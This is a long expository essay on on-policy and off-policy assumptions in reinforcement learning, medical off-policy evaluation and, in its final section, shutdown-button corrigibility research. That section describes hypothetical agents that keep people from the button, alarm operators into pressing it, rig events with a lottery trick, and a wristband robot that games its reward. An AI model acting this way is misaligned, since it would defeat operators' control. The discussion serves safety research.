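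In his 1954 paper, Bellman had described a related method that he called approximation in policy space. The agent guesses a simple fixed policy, such as always putting all its money into the same investment, and calculates what that would earn. It then works out the return from one free choice followed by the fixed policy, then from two free choices followed by it, and so on. The return never falls from one round to the next. Howard's method differs in assuming that the agent will keep following the improved policy rather than go back to the original guess. Howard did not know of Bellman's idea at the time, though he thought his adviser might have.

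### Why the two routes meet

Using Howard's method, the managers judged each change as if they would go back to their old habits after the next breakdown or repair, but then they made all the changes permanent. The policy improvement theorem shows that, despite this mismatch, the new policy is at least as good as the old one.

Write $q_\pi(s,a)$ for the value of taking action *a* once in state *s* and following π afterwards. Suppose a new policy π′ picks, in every state, an action whose value on this measure is at least $v_\pi(s)$. If $S_1, S_2, \ldots$ are the states that follow *s* and $R_1, R_2, \ldots$ the rewards, then

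$$\begin{aligned}
v_\pi(s) &\le q_\pi(s,\pi'(s)) = E_{\pi'}[R_1 + \gamma v_\pi(S_1)] \\
&\le E_{\pi'}[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 v_\pi(S_2)] \\
&\le \cdots \le v_{\pi'}(s)
\end{aligned}$$

In each line, the agent follows the new policy for one step longer before returning to the old one. Because the new action is at least as good in every state, the extra step never lowers the value. If the agent never returns to the old policy, the value is that of the new policy.

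The process stops when no single change would help in any state. At that point $v_\pi(s)$ equals the highest $q_\pi(s,a)$ in every state, as the Bellman optimality equation requires, so the policy is optimal. If there are finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many policies that choose one action per state. The process never returns to a worse policy, so it eventually reaches an optimal one.

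When an agent has finished policy iteration, its current policy is optimal, so it gets the same forecast whether it assumes it will keep following that policy or act as well as possible. This is probably why people in the field could often leave the assumption unstated. But if something regularly replaces the actions the agent chooses, the agent never follows the policy it has calculated, and the two forecasts differ however long it plans.

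### Q-learning and Sarsa

Policy iteration needs a model of the world. An agent without one can learn from experience instead, by keeping an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the value of each action in each state and adjusting it after every step. Suppose it takes action *A* in state *S*, receives reward *R*, and arrives in state *S′*, where its next action will be *A′*. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, and Sarsa, a slightly later method whose name spells out *S, A, R, S′, A′*, make these adjustments:

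$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad Q(S,A) \leftarrow Q(S,A) + \alpha\,[\,R + \gamma \max_{a} Q(S',a) - Q(S,A)\,]$$

$$\text{Sarsa:}\quad Q(S,A) \leftarrow Q(S,A) + \alpha\,[\,R + \gamma\, Q(S',A') - Q(S,A)\,]$$

The step size α controls how far each experience moves the estimate. The two updates differ only in the term after γ. Q-learning uses the estimate for the best action available in the next state, while Sarsa uses the estimate for the action the agent takes there. Q-learning therefore makes the off-policy assumption and Sarsa the on-policy one.

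The difference matters because a learning agent has to explore. If it always took the action that currently looked best, it might never discover a better one. A common solution is to take the best-looking action 90% of the time and a random one the other 10%.

Sutton and Barto compare the two methods on a grid 4 squares high and 12 wide. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right. The ten squares between them are a cliff. Each move gives a reward of −1, except that moving onto the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest route goes up one square, along the edge of the cliff and down again, which takes 13 moves.

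On each of the ten squares beside the cliff, the agent explores with probability 0.1 and then picks one of four directions, so it has a 2.5% chance of stepping off. Ignoring the start square and any detours, the chance that it falls while walking along the edge is

$$1 - 0.975^{10} \approx 0.22$$

For a walk along the edge, the chance of falling is 22% if the agent is still exploring and zero if it always takes the best-looking action.

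To see how this affects learning, take the last square beside the cliff, two moves from the goal. Suppose the agent's estimates are already correct for perfect play: −2 for moving right, −4 for moving up or left, and −113 for stepping off, because it would pay 100 and then need another 13 moves. Q-learning values arriving on this square at −2, the best of the four. Sarsa's figure depends on what the agent does next, and on average it is

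$$0.925 \times (-2) + 0.05 \times (-4) + 0.025 \times (-113) \approx -4.9$$

So under Sarsa, the risk of randomly stepping off lowers the estimate for the move that led to this square, and later the estimates for the moves before it. Under Q-learning, the −113 never affects those estimates, because stepping off is never the best action.

Q-learning learns the route along the edge, and Sarsa learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid. A route along the top row, for instance, takes 17 moves. During learning, the Sarsa agent does better. Counting only the ten edge squares, an exploring agent on the short route falls about 0.29 times per completed trip and so loses about 29 points, far more than the 4 points lost by taking the longer route. More training does not fix this, because the agent can keep falling even when Q-learning's estimates are exactly right for the optimal policy.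 If the designer then switches exploration off, the Q-learning agent does better, with 13 moves to 17. If exploration fades gradually instead, both agents learn the short route.

Q-learning suits an agent whose random moves will stop after training, and Sarsa suits one that will keep making them. A designer can also treat permanent random moves as part of the world. "Move right" would then mean "go right with probability 0.925 and in each other direction with probability 0.025", and the optimal policy would account for the danger of the edge. Assuming the best later actions is harmful here only when the calculation leaves out something that will change those actions. Exploration is one example, and interruptions by human operators, which AI safety researchers studied later, are another.

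### Rollout: assuming a weaker player

Running policy iteration on every state of a game like backgammon would take far too long, but a program can run a single round of it for the position on the board. For each legal move, the program plays the game out many times with random dice, using a simple "base" policy for both sides, then makes the move with the best average result. Backgammon players call this a rollout. Galperin (1994) presented the method as a way to use parallel supercomputers. Tesauro and Galperin (2025) tested it with players of very different strengths in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, which dates from 1996.

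The policy improvement theorem applies, so with enough simulations the program plays at least as well as its base policy against the opponent it has simulated. But it underestimates how well it will play later. Suppose a quiet move leads to a position worth 5 however the game continues. A bold move leads to a position where one follow-up earns 10 and all others earn nothing, and the base policy picks that follow-up three times in ten. The program values the bold move at 3, so it makes the quiet one. If it had made the bold move, it would have run another rollout on its next turn, found that the one follow-up was worth 10, and played it. The bold move was therefore worth 10 to this program, which undervalued it by assuming that the base policy would choose its later moves.

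Even so, the gains in backgammon were large. Tesauro and Galperin used TD-Gammon, a strong program that had learned by playing against itself, as the standard opponent. Rollouts cut the losses of a small neural network, which played at about the level of a human beginner, from 0.65 points per game to 0.02. A better network went from losing by 0.32 points per game to winning by 0.04. Rollouts even helped a player that moved at random, cutting its average error per move from 0.330 points to 0.131.

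When TD-Gammon was the base player, its error fell from 0.0120 to 0.0018, but the same network had produced the data used to grade the moves, which may make the improvement look larger than it was. These rollouts stopped after seven steps and used the network's estimate of the position reached. Errors tended to shrink by a larger factor when the base player was stronger. One would expect this if rollouts with weak base players undervalue difficult moves, though Tesauro and Galperin suggested that it might reflect how policy iteration converges.

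The natural remedy is to repeat the process with the rollout player as the new base player. In backgammon, each rollout decision took about a million base-player decisions, so each decision using rollouts of the rollout player would take about a trillion. *On-Line Policy Iteration for Infinite Horizon Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2021) describes a version that needs less computation, for problems in which the same states recur. Whenever the agent finds a better action in a state it visits, it adds that action to its base policy, so later simulations assume the improved policy. The policy stops changing after finitely many stages, but it is only locally optimal, because the agent improves it only in the states it visits.

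### QMDP: assuming the uncertainty will vanish

Rollout underestimates how well the agent will play in the future, while a shortcut called QMDP overestimates it. QMDP is for agents that cannot see which state they are in, such as a robot that does not know which of two identical corridors it has entered. The agent's belief, *b*, gives the probability of each state. Planning over every belief the agent might come to hold takes a great deal of computation.

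QMDP, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced, starts by solving the much easier problem in which the agent always sees the state. This gives a value $Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)$ for each action in each state. The agent then averages these values over its belief and picks the action with the highest average:

$$Q(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\, Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)$$

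This amounts to assuming that the agent will see the state clearly from the next step on. It is an extreme off-policy assumption, because the assumed policy relies on information the agent won't have. It also gives the agent no reason to act just to reduce its uncertainty, since it assumes all uncertainty is about to vanish anyway.

Suppose a prize worth 10 is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the agent can open only one. It can first pay 1 to look inside, or wait at no cost and learn nothing. A reward received one step later counts for 0.9 times as much.

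| Action now | QMDP score | True value if the agent acts as well as it can afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Open a box | 5 | 5 |
| Look | −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 | −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 |
| Wait | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 |

The agent should look and then open the right box. Under QMDP it waits, because it expects to know at the next step which box is right, even without looking. At the next step it knows no more than before, so it waits again for the same reason. It ends up with nothing, like the naive agent that always planned to collect a growing reward one step later. If waiting were not an option, the QMDP agent would choose to look, but only because looking delays the decision. It would rate looking inside an empty cupboard just as highly if that also reduced its reward by 1.

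Exact planning avoids this mistake by assuming that the agent will know only what it learns from its observations. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, explain that this approach does not distinguish between acting on the world and gathering information. Every action leads to a new state and a new belief, and looking is valuable because the new belief helps the agent choose better.

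QMDP remains useful because it gives an upper bound on the value of any policy. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that its update never gives a lower value than the exact update. If a planning program finds a policy whose value is close to the bound, no other policy can be much better. Krale, Koops and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs*, compare QMDP with tighter bounds, which assume that the agent learns the state only after a delay.

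Their example resembles the boxes without the option to look. The agent earns 1 for correctly guessing which of two states it is in, and while it waits, the state has a 20% chance of switching at each step. Guessing at once is worth 0.5, and waiting cannot improve on that. With a discount factor of 0.9, QMDP scores waiting at 0.9. Assuming that the agent learns the state one step late lowers the score to 0.72, because the state may have switched since. Assuming a two-step delay lowers it to about 0.55, which is much closer to the true value but still above 0.5, so an agent choosing by these scores would never guess.

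## From 2000: estimating one policy's outcomes from another policy's records

Policy iteration and rollouts need a model of the world. A hospital that wants to know how many patients would survive under a new treatment rule rarely has a model it trusts, and it cannot experiment freely on patients. It does have records of what happened under the treatments its doctors chose. Q-learning can use such records to estimate outcomes only for the best policy, and the hospital needs a method that works for any rule it might propose.

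Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000) studied the general problem, which researchers now call off-policy evaluation, in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*. The behaviour policy produced the records, and the target policy is the one whose outcomes someone wants to know. An agent can follow only one policy at a time, but it can learn about many from a single set of records.

### Importance sampling

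The basic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to records that the target policy would have produced more often than the behaviour policy did, and less weight to those it would have produced less often.

Write β for the behaviour policy and π for the target policy. Both policies face the same world, so if we divide a complete history's probability under π by its probability under β, the world's factors cancel and only the policies' factors remain:

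$$w(h_n) = \frac{P(h_n \mid \pi, \mu)}{P(h_n \mid \beta, \mu)} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(a_i \mid h_{i-1}, \pi)}{P(a_i \mid h_{i-1}, \beta)}$$

The weight therefore depends only on how likely each policy was to take the recorded actions. Precup and colleagues applied such weights to total rewards. Putting the indicator $I_X$ in place of the reward gives the probability of an event X under the target policy, and an estimate of it from *N* records:

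$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \mu)\, I_X(h_n) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \beta, \mu)\, w(h_n)\, I_X(h_n) \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} w(h^{(k)})\, I_X(h^{(k)})$$

Here $h^{(k)}$ is the *k*-th record. The estimate is right on average, and nobody has to know how the world works.

The weighted estimate can have high variance because a few records can carry much of the total weight. Suppose that at each of ten steps the behaviour policy takes a certain action half the time, while the target policy takes it 90% of the time. Each step multiplies a record's weight by 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 if the record contains the action, and by 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2 if it doesn't. A record with the action at all ten steps has a weight of 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. About ten out of 10,000 records will have this weight, and on average they carry 35% of the total.

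A common measure of the damage is the effective sample size. It is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. The average weight is 1. The average squared weight for one step is 0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64, so for ten steps it is 1.64¹⁰, or about 141. The 10,000 records carry roughly as much information as 10,000 ÷ 141 ≈ 71 records from the target policy. If the event has a probability of 30%, the typical error is about 5 percentage points, compared with half a point for 10,000 records from the target policy. Over twenty steps, the same 10,000 records carry less information than a single record from the target policy. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) notes that, under some additional assumptions, the variance must grow exponentially with the number of steps.

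If X can happen only in the first three steps, the analyst can drop the later ratios because they average 1. The average squared weight then falls to 1.64³, or about 4.4, which gives the 10,000 records an effective sample size of about 2,270. The analyst can also divide by the sum of the weights instead of by *N*. This introduces a bias that shrinks as records accumulate, but it keeps the estimated probability between 0 and 1. In Precup and colleagues' tests on 100 randomly generated problems, dividing by the sum of the weights made importance sampling much more accurate.

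### Reducing the variance

Fitting a value model avoids multiplying ratios. The analyst starts with the last decision in each record and fits a model that predicts X from the state and the action. For the decision before it, the analyst averages the model's predictions for the next state over the actions the *target* policy would choose, then fits a new model to those averages. Repeating this back to the first decision gives an estimate, $\hat q(s,a)$, of the probability of X if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and follows π afterwards.

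Every record helps to fit the model, so the variance is usually low. But the method assumes that the state contains everything relevant to the future, and that the model is accurate for the actions π tends to take, even if they are rare in the records. If the model is inaccurate for those actions, the estimate can be wrong even when its variance is low.

Doubly robust estimation uses the weights to correct the fitted model. For a single decision, the estimate is

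$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \Big[\, \hat q(s_k, \pi) + w_k \big( I_X^{(k)} - \hat q(s_k, a_k) \big) \Big]$$

where $\hat q(s_k, \pi)$ is the model's prediction averaged over the target policy's actions, and $I_X^{(k)}$ is 1 if X happened in record *k* and 0 otherwise. The first term is the model's forecast, and the second is the weighted average of its errors.

Suppose doctors treat half of their patients, chosen at random, and the target policy treats everyone. The model predicts that 20% of treated patients die, but 30% do. Treated patients have a weight of 2 and untreated patients a weight of 0. The errors average 0.1 among the treated half, so the correction is 0.5 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.1, and the estimate is 30%. Now suppose the model is right, but the analyst wrongly believes that doctors treat only 40% of patients and so uses a weight of 2.5. The model's errors average zero, so the estimate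 still averages 30%. If both the model and the weight are wrong, the estimate is 20% + 0.5 × 2.5 × 0.1 = 32.5%.

Doubly robust estimation thus needs either the model or the action probabilities to be right. It also reduces variance when the model is good, because the weights apply only to the model's errors. With many decisions, the ratios are still multiplied together, so a poor model leads to high variance again. If no record matches the target policy, every weight is zero and the estimate comes entirely from the model, as *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) points out.

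Many different histories can lead to the same state. State-distribution weighting therefore compares how often each policy would be in a given state at a given step, rather than how likely each policy was to produce a whole history. To estimate this frequency for the target policy, the analyst estimates where its first action leads, then where its next action leads from there, and so on. The analyst then weights each recorded step by the ratio of the two policies' frequencies for its state, multiplied by the ratio of their probabilities for its action.

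In the ten-step example, suppose the state depends only on the previous action. The state ratio and the action ratio are then each 1.8 or 0.2. The average squared weight is 1.64², or about 2.7, at every step after the first, so the 10,000 records are about as informative as 3,700 records from the policy being evaluated, however long the process lasts. Weighting by states works only if the state contains everything relevant to the future and the analyst can estimate the ratios well. If every history leads to a different state, it doesn't reduce the variance. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, found that neither weighting by states nor dropping later ratios is guaranteed to reduce variance over a finite number of steps. They also gave conditions under which the reduction is very large.

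### Untried actions and hidden causes

No estimator can recover the results of an action that nobody tried. Importance sampling would have to divide by zero, and a fitted model can only extrapolate from other actions. However, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that evaluating a policy requires data only on the situations it would reach and the actions it would take in them, which is less than finding the best policy requires.

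Hidden causes of past choices are harder to detect. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill, which doctors can see but which is not in the records.

| | Severe | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that doctors treat | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of death if treated | 40% | 5% |
| Chance of death if untreated | 50% | 10% |

Treatment helps both groups. If the hospital treated everyone, 22.5% of patients would die, and if it treated nobody, 30% would. But in the records, 33% of treated patients died and only 18% of untreated ones, because doctors mostly treated the severe cases. Without the severity column, importance sampling, a fitted model and a doubly robust estimator all give 33% for treating everyone and 18% for treating nobody. More records would make these wrong estimates more precise without correcting them. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026)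 treats agreement between estimators as a useful check, but not as evidence that their shared assumptions hold.

A computer program that chooses its actions at random and logs the probabilities does not have this problem, because no hidden factor influences its choices. Doctors don't record these probabilities, so analysts have to estimate the doctors' policy from the same incomplete records.

### One patient, several risks of death

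Patients and doctors use risk forecasts without always knowing which treatment policy they assume. van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, illustrated this with 2,045 Dutch patients who had started dialysis. Over the study, 749 received a kidney transplant and 1,470 died. For a patient aged 50 on haemodialysis, the ten-year figures were:

| Event | Transplant policy assumed | Risk |
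|---|---|---|
| Death | As usual | 43% |
| Death | No transplants | 59–62% |
| Death before any transplant | As usual | 34% |
| Death or a transplant | As usual | 95% |

The 43% and 59–62% figures are for the same event under different policies. The 34% and 95% figures are for different events, both under treatment as usual.

The figures for treatment as usual are easier to estimate, but they apply to new patients only if doctors keep allocating transplants the same way. To estimate the risk without transplants, researchers can stop following each patient at transplantation and give more weight to similar patients who were still waiting. This is importance sampling with "never transplant" as the target policy. It requires data on whatever influenced both transplantation and survival. A third kind of policy is a proposed rule, such as starting a treatment after one year. Estimating its results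 requires similar assumptions.

Confusing these risks can lead to undertreatment. The developers of QRISK3, a British calculator for the risk of a heart attack or stroke, used data from people who were not taking statins at the start and ignored whether they began later, so the score estimates risk under usual care. A doctor who reads it as the risk without statins will underestimate how much a patient needs them. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Invited Commentary*, observe that doctors who offer treatment to high-risk patients implicitly assume the score is the risk without treatment. It is often unclear which risk a published model estimates. Van Geloven and colleagues discuss 16 models of death on dialysis, and the developers of five did not explain how they had handled transplants.

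### Accurate forecasts that make treatment worse

Even an accurate forecast can lead to harm if a hospital uses it to change the treatment policy it was based on. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer cancer patients, so it treats only those with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so the hospital stops treating them, even though their tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

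Suppose the two kinds of tumour are equally common. Among patients with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive for six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it. Among patients with slow-growing tumours, 60% survive either way. A model fitted when everyone received radiotherapy correctly predicts 40% survival for the fast-growing group and 60% for the slow-growing group. Under the new rule, survival falls to 20% in the fast-growing group and from 50% to 40% overall.

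Yet the model would appear to have improved on a standard check, which measures how often it gives a survivor a higher predicted chance of survival than a non-survivor, counting ties as half. In this example, the score rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the new rule has made the two groups' outcomes more different. Comparing predicted with actual survival would reveal a problem, since the model still predicts 40% for a group in which 20% survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, in their simplified setting, that if a model's predicted rates are correct both before and after a hospital starts using it to choose treatments, the model has changed no outcomes. The hospital needed forecasts of each group's survival both with and without radiotherapy.

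These results come from theory and simulation, so they do not show how often such harm occurs. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, object to the claim that prediction models without causal information may be useless or harmful, because such models are meant to predict outcomes, not the effects of interventions. This is a fair defence of a forecast used to tell patients what to expect, but gives little support to one used to decide who gets the treatment.

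### The AI Clinician

The best-known medical dispute over off-policy evaluation concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the best doses are uncertain. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018) describes a program that learned a dosing policy from intensive-care records. The program sorted patients' conditions into 750 states, chose among 25 dose combinations every four hours, and used policy iteration to maximise survival, with survival scored as 100 and death as −100. On 79,073 admissions from a separate group of hospitals, weighted importance sampling gave the program's policy a median value of 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors.

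Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that a policy of never giving either treatment also scored better than the doctors in most of the 500 models the developers had built. They attributed this to the weights, because a death despite good care counts against the doctors but nearly disappears from the program's score if the program would have chosen differently. Their own version of the program recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

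The developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the score for "no treatment" was misleading because it was based only on patients who had received none, and these were the healthiest. They argued that their program could not be exploiting this because it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. They objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. They also stressed that the program was far from ready for clinical use.

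These are good objections to the attempted replication, but they do not show that 84.5 is right. The developers reported that their model predicted a mortality of 22.47% under the doctors' policy, when the actual figure was 22.5%. This tests on-policy prediction, and a model can pass it while being wrong about doses that doctors seldom gave.

An earlier paper co-written by several of the developers gives more reason for doubt. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained a similar sepsis policy and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of them had received exactly the treatments it recommended throughout, so the others had no weight in the estimate. Those 25 also had unusually short stays. Even a policy of always choosing the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients. One estimator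 ranked "no treatment" above every other policy. A fitted model gave the learned policy a value of about 70, although a value of about 50 would have meant that every patient survived.

The 2018 evaluation of the AI Clinician avoided weights of zero by assuming that doctors would follow the program 99% of the time, but records that disagreed with the program still received very little weight. The program's developers also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched its advice. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern when the advice was random treatment or no treatment, mainly because sicker patients receive larger doses.

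### Reliability in 2025 and 2026

In recent tests, the choice of estimator can still change the conclusion. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) compared several sepsis policies on 500 patients whose records were not used in training. Random treatment had a negative value under doubly robust estimation and a positive one under a fitted value model. One policy, which used a language model to propose treatments, scored higher than the doctors under both. But the effective sample size was low for every policy that differed from the doctors' treatment, so the higher scores are weak evidence that this policy would save lives.

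In simulations, researchers can check the estimates against the truth. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) measured how well different methods ranked policies for Acrobot, a simulated task of swinging up a jointed arm. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, fitted values scored 0.75, doubly robust estimation 0.63 and importance sampling 0.52. The paper's own method, which generates artificial histories for the target policy, scored 0.82. More elaborate corrections don't always beat a fitted model, at least when no hidden causes distort the records.

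*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) supports using the effective sample size to rank evaluations by risk in advance, and warns that a policy looks too good when analysts fit and score it on the same data. Confidence intervals help less than they seem to, because they usually depend on the modelling assumptions that are in doubt. In medicine, the decisive test is a trial with new patients, but Zhao found few such trials.

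Even with a perfect estimator, someone has to choose which policy to evaluate. The dialysis patient's 43% and 59–62% can both be correct, and which to tell her can't be determined from the records. The doctor should assume transplants as usual if she wants to know what will probably happen, but she also needs the risk without a transplant if she is deciding whether to accept one. A hospital assessing a program like the AI Clinician faces a similar choice. It could evaluate the program's recommendations as if doctors would always follow them, but Zhao points out that doctors may change, delay or ignore the advice. Patients would then be treated under a mixture of the program's policy and the doctors', and someone has to specify that mixture before any estimator can evaluate it.

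## 2010 to 2020: making an agent indifferent to events it can influence

A hospital evaluating a treatment program chooses which policy to assume so that its forecast will be accurate. From 2010, some AI safety researchers instead chose the assumed policy to control what an agent has an incentive to do. In their standard problem, the operators want an AI system to pursue one goal until someone presses a button, and then to pursue another, such as shutting down safely. The agent should have no incentive to prevent or cause the press.

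Simply giving the agent both goals does not work. If it expects 100 from its normal goal and 20 from shutting down, it gains 80 by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down were worth 150, it would gain by pressing the button itself or by alarming the operators until they pressed it. The designers cannot balance the two goals in advance because they don't know how much the agent will be able to get from each.

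### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A very intelligent AI could get around this by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong looked for a way to make the AI indifferent instead. As Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, explains, the proposal relies on the fact that adding a constant to a goal does not change which actions serve it best. If *u* scores outcomes by the normal goal and *v* by the goal after the press, the agent receives *v* plus a payment θ when someone presses the button:

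$$\theta = \max E[u] - \max E[v]$$

In the example, θ is 100 − 20 = 80, so the agent expects 100 whether or not anyone presses the button. Both the 100 and the 20 assume that the agent acts optimally afterward, and the 100 is the value of a future that pressing the button rules out.

A designer could instead make the agent believe that the press will never happen, whereas Armstrong's scheme keeps the agent's beliefs accurate. The forum post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* warns that an advanced AI might work out that people had tampered with its beliefs and then change them back.

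The compensating term θ has a flaw, which Arbital credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein. Suppose the agent damages its ability to shut down safely, so that shutting down is worth 5 instead of 20. If it recalculates θ when the button is pressed, θ rises from 80 to 95 and the total is still 100. The agent therefore has no reason to preserve its ability to shut down safely, and if it can rewrite its own code, it has no reason to keep the shutdown function.

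In 2015, Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky examined a related compensating term in the agent's utility function, in the paper that introduced the word "corrigibility". Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, restates their five requirements: the agent should shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, not prevent the press, not cause it, build only successors and helpers that also shut down when someone presses the button, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. Soares and colleagues showed that the designs they considered did not meet the fourth requirement, and they left the problem open.

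Their payment also distorts the agent's choices before the press. After the agent takes an action *a*, the payment in the event of a press is $E[u \mid \text{no press}; a] - E[v \mid \text{press}; a]$. The second term cancels what the agent expects from *v*, so its total expected utility is

$$P(\text{press}; a)\,E[u \mid \text{no press}; a] + P(\text{no press}; a)\,E[u \mid \text{no press}; a] = E[u \mid \text{no press}; a]$$

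The probability of a press no longer appears in the agent's score, as intended. But the agent now scores each action only by the outcomes where nobody presses the button, and it can influence which outcomes those are. Suppose it holds a lottery ticket with a one in ten chance of winning a prize worth 1, and it builds an arm that presses the button if the ticket loses. The button then stays unpressed only if the ticket wins, so the agent values its position at 1 instead of 0.1. Fallenstein called such a device an "infinite improbability drive". Arbital gives the example of an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth. The agent arranges to press the button if the asteroid hits, and then plans as if this made a hit less likely.

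Armstrong and O'Rourke give a condition under which this kind of reasoning is safe. They prove that if an event is unriggable, an agent that receives the same fixed reward whenever the event happens will act exactly as if it believed the event was impossible. The agent can use the lottery trick because it can rig the button.

### The wristband robot

Armstrong and O'Rourke's main example is a robot that hands out over-18 wristbands at a concert and later works at the bar. Half of the people who arrive are adults. The robot sees whether each person looks adult, which is right two times in three, and then gives a wristband, refuses one, or asks for ID. Asking for ID always gives the right answer but reduces the robot's reward by 1. If the robot doesn't ask, a human checks the person's ID 1% of the time. If the robot was wrong, the human corrects the mistake and the robot loses 1. At the bar,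 it gains 1 for serving someone who has a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone who doesn't.

If the door were its only job, the robot would be honest. When someone looks adult, giving a wristband has an expected cost of 1/3 × 1/100 = 1/300, refusing one costs 2/300, and asking for ID costs 1. The figures for giving and refusing swap when someone looks underage. If the bar were its only job, it would serve exactly those with wristbands. The trouble comes from adding the two rewards together:

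| Policy at the door | Expected penalties | Expected reward at the bar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wristbands for those who look adult | −1/300 | 1/2 | 149/300 |
| Wristbands for everyone | −1/200 | 199/200 | 99/100 |
| ID check for everyone | −1 | 1/2 | −1/2 |

The robot gives everyone a wristband because this almost doubles its reward. The designers wanted the robot to use wristbands to identify whom to serve. But "this person has a wristband" is a riggable event, and the robot raises the event's probability from 1/2 to 199/200 by handing out wristbands.

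### Rewards that depend on a counterfactual

Armstrong and O'Rourke's first remedy, the policy counterfactual, replaces the riggable event X with the event Y, "X would have happened if the robot had always followed a default policy". The probability of Y after a history *h* is

$$I_Y(h) = \sum_{s} \mu(s_0 = s \mid h) \sum_{h_n} \mu(h_n \mid s_0 = s, \pi_0)\, I_X(h_n)$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state, which for the robot is the person's true age group. The first factor represents what the robot has learned about $s_0$, and the inner sum is the chance of X from that state under the default policy π₀. The published equation has π instead of π₀ in the inner sum, but it must be π₀, as in the definition that leads up to the equation, because otherwise the robot's own policy would affect Y again.

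For the robot, the default policy π₀ is to ask everyone for ID. Under π₀, adults get wristbands and others do not, so Y has the same probability as "this person is an adult", which the robot cannot change. The robot never has to follow π₀, which would do badly because it asks for ID even at the bar, where that action serves a drink at random. The expected total under π₀ is −1.

The second remedy, the causal counterfactual, uses the rare human checks. The robot earns 1 for serving a drink to someone whose ID a human has checked and found valid, and loses 1 if a human has checked and found no valid ID. Drinks for everyone else earn nothing. The robot can't influence whom the humans check, and it can't tell whether they checked someone whose wristband was already right. Anyone a human has checked has the correct wristband status, so extra wristbands earn the robot nothing. At the bar, it still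 serves only people with wristbands, because a human might have approved them and might have rejected anyone without one.

The expected totals below assume that the robot serves drinks in the best way for each reward.

| The reward for a drink depends on | Wristbands for those who look adult | Wristbands for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the person has a wristband | 149/300 | 99/100 |
| Whether they would have one if the robot always asked for ID | 1/6 | 49/300 |
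| What a human check found | 1/600 | 0 |

Both remedies make honesty the better policy, but each has a drawback for the operators. Under the policy counterfactual, the wristband matters only as evidence of age. If a manager takes a wristband from a drunk adult, the robot will keep serving that person as long as it believes they are an adult. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore consider this method unsuitable when people want to use the event to control the agent. The causal counterfactual keeps that control, because the wristband determines what the robot does once it is settled, but it needs a source of checks that the robot can neither influence nor rule out. If the robot saw the inspectors go home, drinks would be worth nothing to it, so it would have no reason to care whom it served. The rewards are also small. Serving someone who looks adult is worth only 2/299 after the robot has given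 them a wristband and no penalty has followed, so a small unintended benefit from extra wristbands could outweigh the reason for honesty.

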